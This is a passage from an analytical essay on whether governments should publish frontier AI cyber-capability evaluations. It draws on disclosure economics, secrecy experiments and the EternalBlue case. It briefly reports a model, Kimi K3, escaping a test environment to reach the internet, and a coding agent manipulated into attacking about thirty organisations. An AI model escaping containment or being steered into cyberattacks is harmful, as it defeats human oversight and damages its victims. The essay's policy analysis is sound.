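In CAISI's figures, GPT-5.5 was also slightly ahead on the agency's own set of capture-the-flag problems, with 70.5% to Mythos Preview's 65.6%, but Mythos Preview led by more than 16 percentage points on ExploitBench. An agency could have made either model look more dangerous, using accurate numbers, by publishing only one of these results.

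In an article on open-weight models, UK AISI also explained that it chose GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro because each was a candidate for the strongest open-weight model at cyber attack when it was released. Because AISI stated this criterion, readers can notice if it leaves out the next candidate. The same article draws on internal tests from 2025, which suggests that AISI can hold results for months before using them publicly.

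Some British findings reach the public through developers' system cards, so the developers have a say in the wording and perhaps in which findings appear.

Comparing the two countries does not isolate the effect of pressure on the American institute to be quiet, because too many other things differ. UK AISI has far more money and staff than CAISI, so it could publish more even if both institutes had the same policy. It is also a prominent part of its government, while CAISI competes with the NSA for its role. The two institutes share research and wrote the Kimi K3 report together, so they are not independent cases.

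The most important difference is whose models each government tests. OpenAI, Anthropic, DeepSeek and Z.ai are all foreign companies to Britain, so a British official who publishes a weakness in GPT-5.5 does not harm a national champion. Both governments' records are therefore consistent with governments preferring to publish findings about other countries' products. A fairer test would be a British report on a dangerous skill in a model from Google DeepMind, which is based in London but American-owned.

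UK AISI continued to publish while maintaining close ties to security agencies. According to Transformer, a former chief AI officer of GCHQ became its interim director in September 2025, and the institute works with Britain's National Cyber Security Centre. This weakens one explanation for American secrecy, that the involvement of security agencies prevents publication.

Outsiders can fill some of the gaps in either record, at least for open-weight models. In August 2026 a researcher reported that Kimi K3 had escaped a test environment and reached the open internet, and Khanna cited this in his letter. In their assessment, the two governments had mentioned only that the model's safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks. No outsider could have run the same experiment on an unreleased American model.

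### When states reveal secret capabilities

Military planners have faced a similar choice for much longer. In *Conceal or Reveal?* (2020), the political scientists Brendan Rittenhouse Green and Austin Long used Cold War cases to examine this choice for *clandestine capabilities*, which lose much of their military value once an opponent knows about them. For example, if a state reveals that it can secretly read an enemy's orders, the enemy may be more reluctant to start a war, but it may also change its codes.

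On this theory, a state weighs the political benefit of revealing such a capability against the military advantage it would lose. That loss depends mainly on how well the opponent could respond and whether the capability is unique. A state loses little by revealing a capability that the opponent can't counter. A state with three ways of reading the enemy's orders can reveal one and still use the other two, whereas a state with only one will usually hide it.

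For AI evaluations, this predicts that a government will reveal general strength and conceal anything that helps an opponent prepare. The Kimi K3 assessment fits this prediction well. It showed China that the best American models were far ahead at hacking, which may deter China and which China could not quickly change. It did not name those models or describe how they would attack a real target. The classified benchmark in the June order also fits the prediction.

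CAISI's 2025 report on DeepSeek is harder for the theory to explain. American intelligence agencies might have wanted to hijack agents that run on DeepSeek's models, and the company could fix the weakness once it was disclosed. The theory therefore seems to predict that the government would keep the weakness secret, yet CAISI published it. One can reconcile the theory with this decision by pointing out that the jailbreak was a common one, so secrecy had little value, and that the report might discourage people from using Chinese models. But if the assumed benefits can be adjusted afterwards to fit whatever a government did, the theory has not really been tested.

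Military caution is a weaker explanation when the models are American. It could explain why the government would hide the best results for a new model, but CAISI published none of its evaluations of weaker models either. Many of those had been on sale for months, so an opponent could learn what they did by buying a subscription. Commercial confidentiality and the instructions in the AI Action Plan are a better explanation.

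Green and Long were also writing about weapons and intelligence methods that belong to the state, whereas American frontier models belong to companies that advertise them. Their theory treats the state as a single decision-maker, but if the Journal's sources are right, the halt resulted partly from a struggle over which officials would control evaluations, and nobody could predict the winner from a calculation about China.

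CAISI kept publishing reports on Chinese models as their measured gap with American models narrowed. In the spring of 2026 it put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the frontier. It then judged GLM-5.2, released in June, to be similar overall to an American model from the previous December, and in cyber attack to one from February, which implies gaps of about six and four months. If officials published these reports mainly to display American superiority, they should have stopped as the gap closed. Their continued publication is some evidence that CAISI was following its instructions to report on Chinese models even when the results were less flattering to the United States, although the United States was still ahead in every report it released.

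## What outsiders can infer from silence and from unchecked assurances

When neither a developer nor an agency publishes a test result, outsiders still have to decide whether to buy the model, regulate it or worry about it. The silence can be evidence, and its strength depends on who could have published the result and what they wanted readers to believe.

### Why silence can be bad news

In 1981 the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each showed that people who hold evidence sometimes can't gain by hiding it. *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8*, Smith's Stanford course notes, explains why with student grades. Suppose grade averages run evenly from 2.0 to 4.0, and only students with 3.8 or more tell employers theirs. An employer will assume that a silent student has about 2.9, the average for everyone below 3.8, so a student with 3.5 would do better to disclose. Once everyone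 above 2.9 discloses, the average for silent students falls to 2.45, and students between 2.45 and 2.9 have a reason to disclose too. This continues until only the worst student has nothing to gain by disclosing. Economists call this *unravelling*.

Suppose a developer's result on a safety test is equally likely to fall anywhere from 0 (dangerous) to 1 (safe). If only developers with results above some threshold t publish, the silent ones average t/2. Any developer with a result between t/2 and t would look safer by publishing, so the threshold keeps falling until it reaches 0.

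The argument assumes that publishing does the developer no harm. Suppose instead that it lowers the developer's payoff by c, perhaps because rivals learn something useful. A developer exactly at the threshold t gets t − c from publishing and t/2 from silence. These are equal when t = 2c, so if c is 0.1, the bottom 20% stay silent. But according to *Random Disclosure Costs* (2026), full disclosure remains possible if even the worst result is worth at least as much as the developer loses by publishing it.

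### Developers who are not allowed to publish

Grossman and Milgrom also assumed that everyone knows the sender has evidence it could show. Dye (1985) asked in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* why company managers would withhold information that rivals could not use against them. One of his answers was that some managers have no information and can't prove it, so a manager with bad news can pass for one with no news. A developer legally barred from publishing is in much the same position as Dye's uninformed manager, because outsiders see only its silence.

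Suppose the law bars a share q of developers, whatever their results. The others are free to publish and do so only if their result is at least t. The silent group then has two parts. The barred developers make up a share q of all developers and have an average result of 1/2. The free developers with low results make up a share (1 − q)t and have an average of t/2. The average for everyone who is silent is

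$$\frac{q\cdot\frac{1}{2}+(1-q)t\cdot\frac{t}{2}}{q+(1-q)t}.$$

A free developer whose result is exactly t should gain nothing by switching between silence and publication, so this average must equal t. That gives

$$(1-q)t^2+2qt-q=0, \qquad\text{so}\qquad t=\frac{\sqrt{q}}{1+\sqrt{q}}.$$

The total share of silent developers, q + (1 − q)t, simplifies to √q.

| Barred by law (q) | Threshold (t) | Free but silent | All silent (√q) |
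|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.09 | 9% | 10% |
| 4% | 0.17 | 16% | 20% |
| 25% | 0.33 | 25% | 50% |

A rule that bars 4% of developers from publishing therefore lets another 16% withhold results they could publish. The rule also hurts barred developers with good results. A barred developer that scored 0.9 looks no safer than one that scored 0.05 and chose not to publish, because outsiders rate both at 0.17.

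The square root depends on all results being equally likely. If results follow a bell curve, barring 4% of developers from speaking leaves about 14% silent in total. But Smith proves more generally that there is exactly one threshold, which is below the average result and rises with the share of developers who can't speak. So in this model, a developer who is free to speak and has an above-average result always publishes.

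Outsiders also have to guess q, which is hard when the rules themselves are secret. Suppose the law bars 4% of developers from disclosing their results, but outsiders believe it bars 25%. Outsiders will rate a silent developer at 0.33, so every developer who is free to disclose but has a result below 0.33 will stay silent. The total share of silent developers will rise to 36%, and their true average will be about 0.20. Vague talk about national security restrictions therefore benefits developers with bad results, even if few restrictions exist.

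### Proving that the law requires silence

Full disclosure returns if developers are allowed to say whether they are barred from publishing and outsiders can check the answer. A barred developer will then say so, because outsiders will rate it at 1/2, the average for barred developers, and would rate it lower if it stayed silent. Outsiders can then infer that any developer still silent is free to publish, so unravelling starts again.

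Without the check, every developer that was free to disclose but had a result below 1/2 would also claim to be barred, and outsiders would soon learn nothing from the claim. An agency could prevent this by confirming which developers it had restricted.

Partial measures help less than one might expect. With q at 4%, if half of the barred developers can prove their status, the share that is free but silent falls only from 16% to 12%. Dye's *Investor Sophistication and Voluntary Disclosures* also finds, in a related model of a company that investors want to buy, that the company withholds less as investors become more likely to know whether it has information.

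### When officials keep the worst results secret

So far, a legal bar has had nothing to do with what the test found. This is unrealistic, since officials have more reason to restrict an alarming result than a dull one. Suppose 20 of 100 models are dangerous. Officials keep the results secret for 80% of the dangerous models and for 10% of the others, and they publish the rest. That makes 16 secret results for dangerous models and 8 for harmless ones:

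$$P(\text{dangerous}\mid\text{silence})=\frac{16}{16+8}\approx 67\%.$$

Silence has raised outsiders' estimate of the probability of danger from 20% to 67%. The secrecy has protected the details of the test but given outsiders substantial evidence of the most basic finding, that the capability exists. A developer that truthfully announced "we are barred from publishing" would reveal just as much.

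Officials can prevent this only by staying silent equally often about both kinds of model. If they also kept 80% of the harmless results secret, the probability would return to 20%. But to keep the public from guessing at the 16 alarming results, they would have to withhold 64 harmless results instead of 8, so the public would lose 56 reassuring findings.

The same reasoning explains why agencies sometimes neither confirm nor deny that they have a record. Lawyers call this a Glomar response, after the *Glomar Explorer*, a ship that the CIA used to try to raise a sunken Soviet submarine. Imagine that a journalist asks the NSA, for each of the 100 models, whether it has found that the model can attack power stations. If officials truthfully answer "we have no such finding" for 90 models and refuse to answer for 10, the journalist can infer that the NSA has such a finding for those 10. If they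 neither confirm nor deny for all 100, the journalist learns nothing.

Officials have to refuse to confirm or deny findings even when they have nothing to hide. This keeps the public from learning things that could safely be disclosed, and it is hard to police because outsiders can't tell whether a refusal protects a real secret or only keeps up the habit. A single exception can also weaken the practice. If an official reassures a worried customer by denying that the agency has any finding about one popular model, readers will start to wonder about the models for which it refuses to do the same.

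CAISI has produced a similar effect for American models, whether or not anyone intended it. It no longer publishes separate evaluations of them, so readers can infer almost nothing about what its testers found from its silence about a particular model. Its silence about the next leading Chinese model would be more informative, because it usually reports on those, but could still have several explanations, including a result that flattered China or a shortage of staff.

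### Assurances that nobody can check

Unravelling also requires that the sender can prove its claims. Smith mentions auditors and the threat of lawsuits as possible reasons to believe what a company publishes. In *Proprietary and Nonproprietary Disclosures*, Dye (1986) acknowledges that his results depend on such proof, and that many other studies assume announcements are credible only if the sender also does something costly. For a developer, that might mean giving independent testers free access to the model.

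Sam Altman's remark that the government's review of Astra was "productive" does not meet this standard. Officials could contradict him if no review had taken place, but a chief executive could call a review productive whether officials found nothing or found a serious problem in time for the company to fix it.

An assurance that a model is safe is evidence only to the extent that developers of dangerous models are less likely to give it than developers of harmless ones. Of the same 100 models, 20 are dangerous, and we can assume that the developers of all 80 harmless models say theirs are safe. If the developers of all 20 dangerous models say so too, the probability that a model with an assurance is dangerous remains 20%. If fear of exposure stops 6 of those 20 developers, 14 of the 94 models with assurances are dangerous, and the probability falls only to about 15%.

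Developers, like agencies, can publish selectively. According to *Disclosure Games with Large Evidence Spaces* (2019), a common result in models of this problem is that unravelling fails when outsiders don't know how much evidence a sender has and the sender can't prove that it has no more. Suppose a developer runs ten safety tests and publishes the best four. Readers who know there were ten can assume that the other six went badly, but those who know of only four will think they have seen everything.

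People often respond to vague official hints. *Unnamed but Reassuring* (2024) reports two survey experiments with nationally representative samples on *quasi-secrecy*, in which unnamed officials selectively reveal secrets. It argues that such hints can increase support for military action because people infer that the policy is succeeding. Decisions about AI differ from decisions about war, but most of what the public knows about the government's testing framework also comes from anonymous sources.

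### Readers who have only two choices

Grossman and Milgrom assume that readers change their behaviour a little whenever their opinion changes a little. Many real decisions offer only a few options, such as whether a hospital buys an AI model or a minister permits it. *Withholding Verifiable Information* (2022) finds that senders can keep some results hidden when their audience has only a few possible actions.

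For example, suppose a hospital buys any model whose expected safety result is at least 0.4. If nobody publishes, the expected result for every model is 0.5, so the hospital buys from anyone. A developer with a result of 0.9 gains no sale by publishing, and one with 0.2 would lose the sale. The hospital therefore has no reason to treat silence as a sign of a bad result. If it raised its standard to 0.6, it would reject silent developers, and those with results of at least 0.6 would have to publish to make a sale.

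A regulator that wants information may therefore get more of it by demanding a higher standard before it approves a model, even if developers have no legal duty to publish. But this works only if the regulator notices what is missing. For example, a minister who never asks how a developer tested its model will not think worse of the developer for not saying.

Smith cites a study which found that managers' earnings forecasts contain bad news more often than these voluntary disclosure models can explain. He suggests that managers may want a reputation for candour or may fear being sued for staying silent. AI developers may have similar motives, since their system cards describe some weaknesses. It is risky to assume that a developer has published all its bad results just because it has published some, since a few admissions can give it a reputation for candour that makes outsiders less likely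 to question what it leaves out.

### Different audiences want different news

In the models above, the developer has one audience and wants only to look safe. In practice, it wants to reassure regulators and hospital managers while also impressing investors, engineers and perhaps the Pentagon. A high score on a test of breaking into computer networks may alarm the first group and please the second.

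Economists have studied a similar conflict faced by companies whose investors reward good news but whose rivals use it to decide whether to enter a market. Smith describes work by Darrough and Stoughton in which a company discloses everything if a rival will probably enter anyway, because it then has little to lose by pleasing investors. When the rival's decision depends on the news, the company may hide some or all of it. In a model by Wagenhofer, companies disclose moderately good results and withhold the rest.

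Wagenhofer's pattern is easy to reproduce for AI. Let y be a model's hacking ability, with all values from 0 to 1 equally likely. Investors value a silent developer at the average ability of all silent developers. Regulators restrict any model with a published score above 0.8, and the restriction costs more than the publicity is worth, so the strongest 20% stay silent. Those models have an average ability of 0.9, which makes silence look good to investors. Developers of weak models then stay silent too, in the hope of passing for strong ones. If s is the score below which they do this, it has to equal the average ability of all silent developers:

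$$s=\frac{s\cdot\frac{s}{2}+0.2\cdot 0.9}{s+0.2}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad s\approx 0.43.$$

Only developers with scores between 0.43 and 0.8 publish. About 63% are silent, including the makers of both the weakest and the most dangerous models. An outsider who sees no cyber score should therefore consider both possibilities, because the rule "silence is bad news" doesn't distinguish a weak model from a dangerous one.

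The example assumes that regulators act only on published scores. The June order invites developers to let regulators see models privately before release. If regulators see every model this way, a developer can't avoid their attention by hiding its score from the public, though it may still hide the score to avoid public alarm.

### Does the word "secret" make information more convincing?

These models describe rational readers. Mark Travers, Leaf Van Boven and Charles Judd, psychologists at the University of Colorado, ran three experiments, reported in *Political Psychology*, to test whether ordinary people judge information to be better when told it is secret. They called this mental shortcut the *secrecy heuristic*.

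*How secrecy can distort data* (2013), a press article reposted on a web forum, describes a first experiment with 97 Americans recruited online. Participants played State Department advisers and decided whether the United States should support four foreign politicians. They read one favourable and one unfavourable fact about each. Some learned that the unfavourable fact was classified and the favourable one public, while others learned the reverse. On a scale from 1 to 5, average support was 2.53 when the unfavourable fact was secret and 3.01 when the favourable fact was.

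The second experiment used real government papers from the 1990s about a sale of fighter jets from Belarus to Peru. One came from the State Department and the other from the National Security Council, and they took different sides. Fifty-six students read both. The researchers chose at random which paper to describe as formerly classified, as Schneier, in *Secret Information Is More Trusted*, notes. On an 11-point scale, the average quality rating was 7.46 for papers with the secret label and 6.93 for papers without it, according to Richey (2013), in *Do Intel Analysts Believe Info Is Good Just Because It's Secret?*

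The effect may have been less general than this average suggests. The press article gives separate ratings for the National Security Council paper, which scored 8 with the label and 6.89 without it. If the two groups of students were about the same size, the State Department paper must have scored roughly 6.9 with or without the label, so the label helped only the National Security Council paper. With 56 students, chance could easily produce such a difference between the papers.

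In the third experiment, secrecy also affected how favourably people judged a policy recommendation. Richey reports a moderate correlation of 0.41 between people's ratings of the information and their ratings of the decision.

The researchers wrote in The New York Times that people inflate the value of secret information simply because it is secret. Dick Heuer, a former CIA officer known for his work on analysts' errors, objected in the comments on Richey's post. He argued that a preference for secret reports is a bias only if those reports are less likely to be right, and nobody had shown that. Another commenter replied that the participants had rated the same information differently depending on its label. That doesn't fully answer Heuer, because a student who can't check a paper about fighter jets might reasonably treat the label as a hint about its quality if classified papers are usually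 better. The experiments show that people rely on the label, but they don't establish that doing so is a mistake.

The three experiments also used small samples of students and internet users rather than officials, and all came from one team, so larger replications by other researchers would be valuable. Most importantly for AI, the participants could read the "secret" information. The finding therefore applies best to leaked reports and to members of Congress in closed briefings, who may give a classified score more weight than a published one that rests on better tests. It is weak evidence of how the public reacts to results it never sees.

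A larger study suggests that visible secrecy can have the opposite effect. For *Classified or Coverup?*, Nyhan, Dickinson and colleagues (2021) recruited 2,524 people online and asked them about TWA Flight 800, an airliner that exploded near New York in 1996. Official investigators blamed the fuel tank, but conspiracy theorists blame a US Navy missile. One group read three government documents that supported the official account. Another read the same text with black boxes added over blank space, so the documents looked censored although nothing was missing. A control group read recipes.

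On a scale from 1 to 6, average belief in the conspiracy was 2.60 in the control group, 2.32 among people who read the documents without black boxes, and 2.52 among those who read them with black boxes. The boxes cancelled about 70% of the documents' effect. The difference between the two versions was small (0.15 standard deviations), but it appeared again in a second experiment. It was no larger among people already inclined to believe in conspiracies.

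The two sets of results are compatible. Travers and colleagues asked mostly about the quality of information that people could read, while Nyhan and colleagues asked whether the government was hiding something. A reader could think both that a classified report is accurate and that officials left out the worst part.

Readers who saw the black boxes became more suspicious, which is the direction Grossman and Milgrom would predict. But a system card that leaves out the number of attempts has no black box to mark the omission. If readers punish only the omissions they can see, a developer that marks what it has withheld will look worse than one that deletes the same material without marking it.

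## Whether security justifies withholding capability findings

Secrecy makes readers suspicious, but officials may sometimes have good reason to accept that cost. The security argument for withholding a capability finding rests on four premises:

- **Help:** publishing the finding would help an attacker or a rival state.
- **Scarcity:** they could not easily get the same help elsewhere.
- **Balance:** the harm would outweigh what the public gains from knowing.
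- **Restraint:** officials who can withhold findings will do so only when the other three premises hold.

The conditions of help, scarcity and balance concern the finding itself, and they can hold for one layer of it and fail for another. Restraint concerns the people who decide whether to withhold the finding, so someone could agree that a particular result is dangerous and still not want any agency to have a general power to hide results.

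### What an attacker would learn

*Information Hazards* (Bostrom, 2011) defines an *information hazard* as a risk that true information, if it spreads, will cause harm or enable someone to cause it. A *data hazard* comes from specifics, such as the genetic sequence of a deadly virus. An *idea hazard* comes from a general idea, even without the details. For example, a capable physicist who learns that a fission bomb is possible may work out the details. An *attention hazard* can come from facts that are already public, because an attacker with many options benefits from knowing which ones his victims fear most.

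For model M, the risk differs greatly from layer to layer:

| Layer | What an attacker could gain | Case for secrecy |
|---|---|---|
| Product (the hospital flaw) | A way in, without needing M at all | Strong until hospitals install the repair |
| Tasks | Training material for a better hacking model | Strong while the test is in use |
| Method | Tools that get more out of a model | Strong for the tools, weak for the number of attempts |
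| Score | Help in choosing between models | Weak once M is on sale |
| Existence | A hint about what to try | Weak, unless few people would have thought of it |

The tasks deserve protection even if they contain no attack on a real victim. Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* notes, in discussing the government's classified cyber benchmark, that detailed offensive tests could show malicious actors how to evaluate or improve their own systems. The method is harder to judge as a whole because its parts carry different risks. Readers need to know that M had ten attempts per program, and the number doesn't help an attacker, who would keep trying anyway. But custom software that guides M through a 30-step intrusion could turn a mediocre hacker into a good one.

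The best argument for hiding even the existence of a capability is Bostrom's point about the atomic bomb, that a successful demonstration shows rivals their effort will not be wasted. For hacking in general, it is too late to hide this, because rivals already know that AI can do it. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) reports that in September 2025 Anthropic detected a campaign in which a Chinese state-sponsored group had manipulated Anthropic's coding agent into attacking about thirty organisations. The agent did an estimated 80 to 90% of the tactical work. The group had an account and could find out what the model did well by trying it.

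A defender of secrecy can reply that some skills are more surprising than others. An attacker learns very little from reading that M is good at hacking, but would learn where to focus from reading that M is unusually good at taking over one brand of water-pump controller. The reply is sound, and it supports secrecy about specific, unexpected skills that water companies have not yet had time to guard against.

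Hiding the existence of a capability is also difficult. Bostrom warns that clumsy suppression often backfires, because an adversary who notices it may conclude that the idea is valuable and invest more in it. He cites *Spycatcher*, a rather dull memoir that became a bestseller in the 1980s after Margaret Thatcher's government tried to ban it. If officials go silent only about alarming models, their silence reveals that an alarming capability exists.

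Calling something an information hazard does not show that anyone should withhold it. Bostrom only lists ways that true information can do harm, and he explicitly leaves open how common or serious those harms are and how they compare with the benefits.

### How long the help stays scarce

Secrecy achieves little if an attacker can download and test an equally capable model. In July 2026, UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimated that two leading open-weight models lagged the frontier by four to seven months. AISI had measured a lag of six to ten months for open models released between January and September 2025.

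The estimate combines two kinds of test. On 70 short cyber tasks, with five attempts at each, GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best closed models released four months before it, and DeepSeek V4-Pro matched one released five months before it. On a simulated company network, GLM-5.2 got as far as a model almost seven months older. DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse there than a model seven months older that had not been at the frontier, so its lag on long attacks was probably more than seven months. AISI gives the simulated networks less weight because it has only a few of them.

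Suppose the NSA tests model M on January 1 and M goes on sale six weeks later. If the estimate holds, an open-weight model with similar skills will appear between mid-June and mid-September. Yet an official who cannot set an earlier declassification date would normally classify M's score for ten years, about 17 times as long as the longest lag in the estimate. The test tasks could justify a longer period, because the NSA can reuse them on M's successors.

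The lag could be longer for newer models. AISI warns that its result does not predict whether open models will match the large jumps that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April 2026. The evidence from Kimi K3, which appeared three months after those jumps, is mixed. Woodward and Rogoyski report that Kimi K3 completed the simulated attack "The Last Ones" once in ten attempts, while the strongest closed models succeeded six or seven times. GPT-5.5 had succeeded only twice in ten, so Kimi K3 was not far behind it on this test, although a difference of one success in ten could easily be chance. Kimi K3 was further behind GPT-5.5 on ExploitBench.

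A lag of even a few months can be very valuable. AISI describes it as a window in which defenders with access to the best closed models can prepare before the same capabilities spread without safeguards. Those capabilities may also be much cheaper once they spread. On tasks that both models solved every time, DeepSeek V4-Pro cost $0.28 per task and the closed model it matched cost $12.50.

But the window exists because attackers lack the model, and hiding the finding does little to extend it. Someone who reads that Mythos Preview earned 57% of the points on ExploitBench still can't use Mythos Preview. AISI itself published the size of the gap without closing it. Publication could make thieves more eager to steal M's weights, or criminals more determined to get past its safeguards. That risk is real, but it is smaller than the risk of releasing the model, which officials sometimes seem to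 have in mind when they defend secrecy about the results.

The premise that the withheld information is scarce is much stronger for nuclear weapons. If an NNSA expert confirmed that M's bomb design would work, that confirmation could remain valuable for decades, regardless of which models people can download.

### What defenders and customers lose

If the government tells only trusted partners what a frontier model can do, those partners can strengthen their defences before attackers learn of it, but everyone else gets no warning.

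Suppose 1,000 hospitals run vulnerable systems. One hundred are trusted partners and protect themselves either way. If officials say nothing, attackers break into 2% of the other 900, or 18 hospitals. If officials announce what M can do, without revealing any flaw, half of the 900 take precautions that work. The announcement also encourages attackers, so they succeed more often against the 450 that remain. It does more harm than good only if their success rate there rises above 4%, because 4% of 450 is again 18. In general, if a share p of the unwarned hospitals protects itself, publication reduces the number of break-ins as long as attackers' success rate against the rest rises by a factor of less than

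$$\frac{1}{1-p}.$$

If 50% of hospitals act on the warning, that factor is 2. If only 10% do, it is about 1.1, and even slight encouragement to attackers makes publication a mistake.

The value of a warning therefore depends largely on whether its audience can act on it. Woodward and Rogoyski give some reason for optimism. The AI-run campaigns observed so far exploited unpatched systems, default passwords and exposed services, and a hospital can fix those without knowing which test tasks M solved. But a small clinic with no security staff may not act on even a clear warning.

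There is no general rule that AI helps cyber attackers more than defenders. Lohn (2025), in *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance*, collected nine arguments that cyber conflict favours attackers and nine that it favours defenders, then considered how AI might change each. One argument for attackers is that they need only one success, while arguments for defenders include that they outnumber attackers and can observe their own networks. Lohn found the field too varied for a single answer and described his assessments as preliminary. An official who withholds a finding because "AI favours the attacker" is assuming something this research does not establish.

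Customers have interests besides protection from hackers. A hospital that lets M read patient records should know how easily an outsider can misdirect it, and arguably the patients should too. Semafor's column was fairly relaxed about the government's secret framework, but it still pointed out that nobody approves medicines or tests car safety by secret methods. It compared today's AI to the aircraft of the 1920s, which took decades of regulation and research to make safe. That comparison weakens the case for secrecy, because aviation became safer partly through accident investigators who published their findings.

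Buyers also need findings to choose between products. If the government tests a model and says nothing, customers will not know which tests were run, what counted as a pass or how the model compares with competing models, as Campus Technology observes. The Democratic senators who wrote to the administration in August 2026 also feared that unpredictable restrictions on American models would push businesses and governments towards Chinese ones that looked easier to obtain.

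The government could give customers a simple verdict and withhold the evidence, which would help if the verdict were right, but tests often contain mistakes. In February 2026 OpenAI published an audit of SWE-bench Verified, a public set of 500 software-repair problems. The audit examined 138 problems that models often failed and found that at least 59% of them (about 82 problems, or 16% of the whole set) had tests that rejected correct solutions. In June, Epoch AI issued a corrected version of its mathematics benchmark FrontierMath that addressed errors in 42% of the problems.

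A grading error like those in SWE-bench would be dangerous in a classified test. M solved 17 of the NSA's 25 tasks. If the grading program rejected five correct solutions among its eight failures, the true score would be 22, and officials might have wrongly decided that M was not a covered frontier model. The developer's engineers know how M works and might otherwise notice the error, but they never see the tasks. And although a developer would ordinarily have a reason to dispute a bad grade, it has little reason to complain when the grade puts its model below the threshold.

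Such errors can be found without public access. Epoch keeps most of FrontierMath's problems private and still corrected errors in them. The NSA could likewise have scientists at the national laboratories check its tasks, which weakens the objection. But Epoch also publishes scores that other researchers can compare with their own results, so it has more warning signs and more of a reputation to protect than classified testers do.

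### Whether officials would stop there

Officials know more than outsiders about what foreign intelligence services are looking for. The classification rules also require them to leave information unclassified when they significantly doubt the need to classify it. And needlessly withholding a result is easier to correct than publishing a dangerous one, because officials can release a result later but can't recall it once it is published.

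Officials tend to withhold too much because they may lose their careers for releasing something harmful but will probably never hear about it if they hide something harmless. In 1997 a bipartisan commission under Senator Daniel Patrick Moynihan concluded that the government classified too much and protected its important secrets less well as a result. At a House hearing in 2004, Carol Haave, a senior Pentagon official, estimated that about half of classified information was overclassified.

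Haave's figure was an experienced official's estimate, not a measurement, and "overclassified" can mean either that a document was marked too high or that it should not have been classified at all. Official counts are more reliable evidence of how secrecy spreads. The Information Security Oversight Office counted about 39,000 original classification decisions in fiscal 2016 and about 55 million derivative ones. People therefore carried over existing markings roughly 1,400 times for each time an authorised official considered whether disclosure would do damage. A restraint rule aimed at the original decision governs only a tiny share of these decisions. The ratio does not show how much classification was unnecessary, because much of the derivative classification was ordinary email about subjects that really were secret. The appeals panel's backlog of more than 1,200 cases indicates that later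 correction is slow.

Officials treated the government's AI framework as unclassified in August 2026 and then withheld it in full in October, which is not reassuring either.

A defender of withholding can weaken the premise to say that officials need only do better than a rule of publishing everything. This is reasonable, since the system might still be worth having if half of its secrets are needless but the other half prevent disasters. But then the balance premise has to apply to the whole system, including its needless secrets, and an official can no longer defend the system with one frightening example. Excessive secrecy also makes the necessary secrets harder to keep. In his opinion on the Pentagon Papers, Justice Stewart wrote that "when everything is classified, then nothing is classified", because careless and cynical people stop taking the markings seriously.

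### Software flaws and EternalBlue

The United States has had a formal procedure for a closely related choice since 2010, when the government created the Vulnerabilities Equities Process. When an agency finds a *zero-day*, a software flaw that the program's maker doesn't know about, the process determines whether to report the flaw for repair or keep it for hacking. This kind of case corresponds to M's hospital flaw, which is in the product layer.

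According to Zero Day's *U.S. Government Disclosed 39 Zero-Day Vulnerabilities in 2023, Per First-Ever Report*, the agency that finds a flaw recommends whether to disclose it. Other agencies then have five days to say how either choice would affect their work, and their representatives vote if they can't agree. They reconsider each withheld flaw every year, or within a day if they learn that criminals or foreign states are exploiting it. The charter, revised in 2017, favours disclosure unless there is a "demonstrable, overriding interest" in using the flaw. As written, the process is close to the four-premise argument, with regular checks on scarcity and balance.

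The process is harder to assess in practice. The NSA says it has released more than 91% of the flaws that went through its internal review, and that vendors had already fixed some of the others. But current and former officials told The Japan Times (2015) that the agency often used flaws in its own attacks before disclosing them. The 91% figure counts these flaws as disclosed, even if the NSA exploited them for years first. Agencies can also skip the joint review for flaws they buy under a nondisclosure agreement or receive from certain foreign partners.

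The first official count of disclosed flaws came out as the Biden administration was ending. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence's *FY23 VEP Annual Report Unclassified Appendix* puts the number at 39 for fiscal 2023. Twenty-nine were new to the process, and agencies had withheld the other ten, about a quarter of the total, in at least one earlier year.

The one-page document omits the number of flaws withheld, so readers cannot check the 91%. If the NSA's rate applied to new flaws in 2023, agencies would have withheld only about three of them, and the ten late disclosures would equal more than three years of withheld flaws, released at once. That is possible, but agencies may instead withhold more than the NSA's percentage suggests. The document also omits how many of the 39 flaws vendors later repaired, because the intelligence agencies do not collect that information. The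 government therefore cannot fully assess the benefit of disclosure, which it is supposed to weigh against the benefit of withholding.

EternalBlue, a hacking tool built on a flaw in Microsoft Windows, shows how the judgment that security justifies withholding can go wrong. According to former NSA employees in a May 2017 Washington Post article, reprinted in the Daily Herald as *NSA never intended for its hacking tool to get out*, the agency used the tool for more than five years. Some officials discussed whether the flaw was dangerous enough to tell Microsoft about, but one former employee called the intelligence gathered with the tool "unreal".

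In August 2016 a group called the Shadow Brokers began publishing stolen NSA tools. The NSA eventually warned Microsoft, which issued a patch in March 2017. On May 12 attackers used EternalBlue, one of the stolen tools, to spread WannaCry, a program that encrypted data on hundreds of thousands of computers and demanded payment. It disrupted British hospitals and many other organizations.

The help premise plainly held for EternalBlue. Scarcity held for years, then failed overnight through theft, without anyone having to rediscover the flaw. In the early years, the NSA required a supervisor's approval for each target, which addressed some of the danger but could not prevent theft. A classified collection of hacking tasks, transcripts and working attack code from frontier models would be similarly attractive to thieves.

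Restraint is more doubtful. Michael Daniel, President Obama's former cybersecurity adviser, told Zero Day that between 2010 and 2013 only the NSA was reviewing flaws, and that its reviews did not go to the National Security Council as the charter required. For part of the time that the NSA used EternalBlue, it was therefore also judging whether to keep a flaw it benefited from. Schneier on Security's *WannaCry and Vulnerabilities* notes that many national security and infrastructure systems contained the same vulnerable software.

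The NSA's defenders have a serious answer. Richard Ledgett, its former deputy director, said that disclosing every flaw would amount to "unilateral disarmament". The delay also gave the US military and other institutions time to update especially vulnerable software, and most American systems escaped the attack. Earlier disclosure would not have protected everyone, since many computers still lacked Microsoft's patch two months after its release, which means p in the hospital calculation was low. Mike McNerney, a former Pentagon cybersecurity official, blamed the lack of a prominent public warning from a senior official about how serious the flaw was. His criticism supports publishing the existence and severity of a danger even when the details must be withheld for a time.

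The analogy with AI has an important limit. Once Microsoft knew about the flaw in Windows, it could fix it, and the fix made the secret worthless to attackers. Publishing a score for M's general hacking skill does not enable a similar fix, so disclosure does less good, though it also reveals less.

### The bird flu papers

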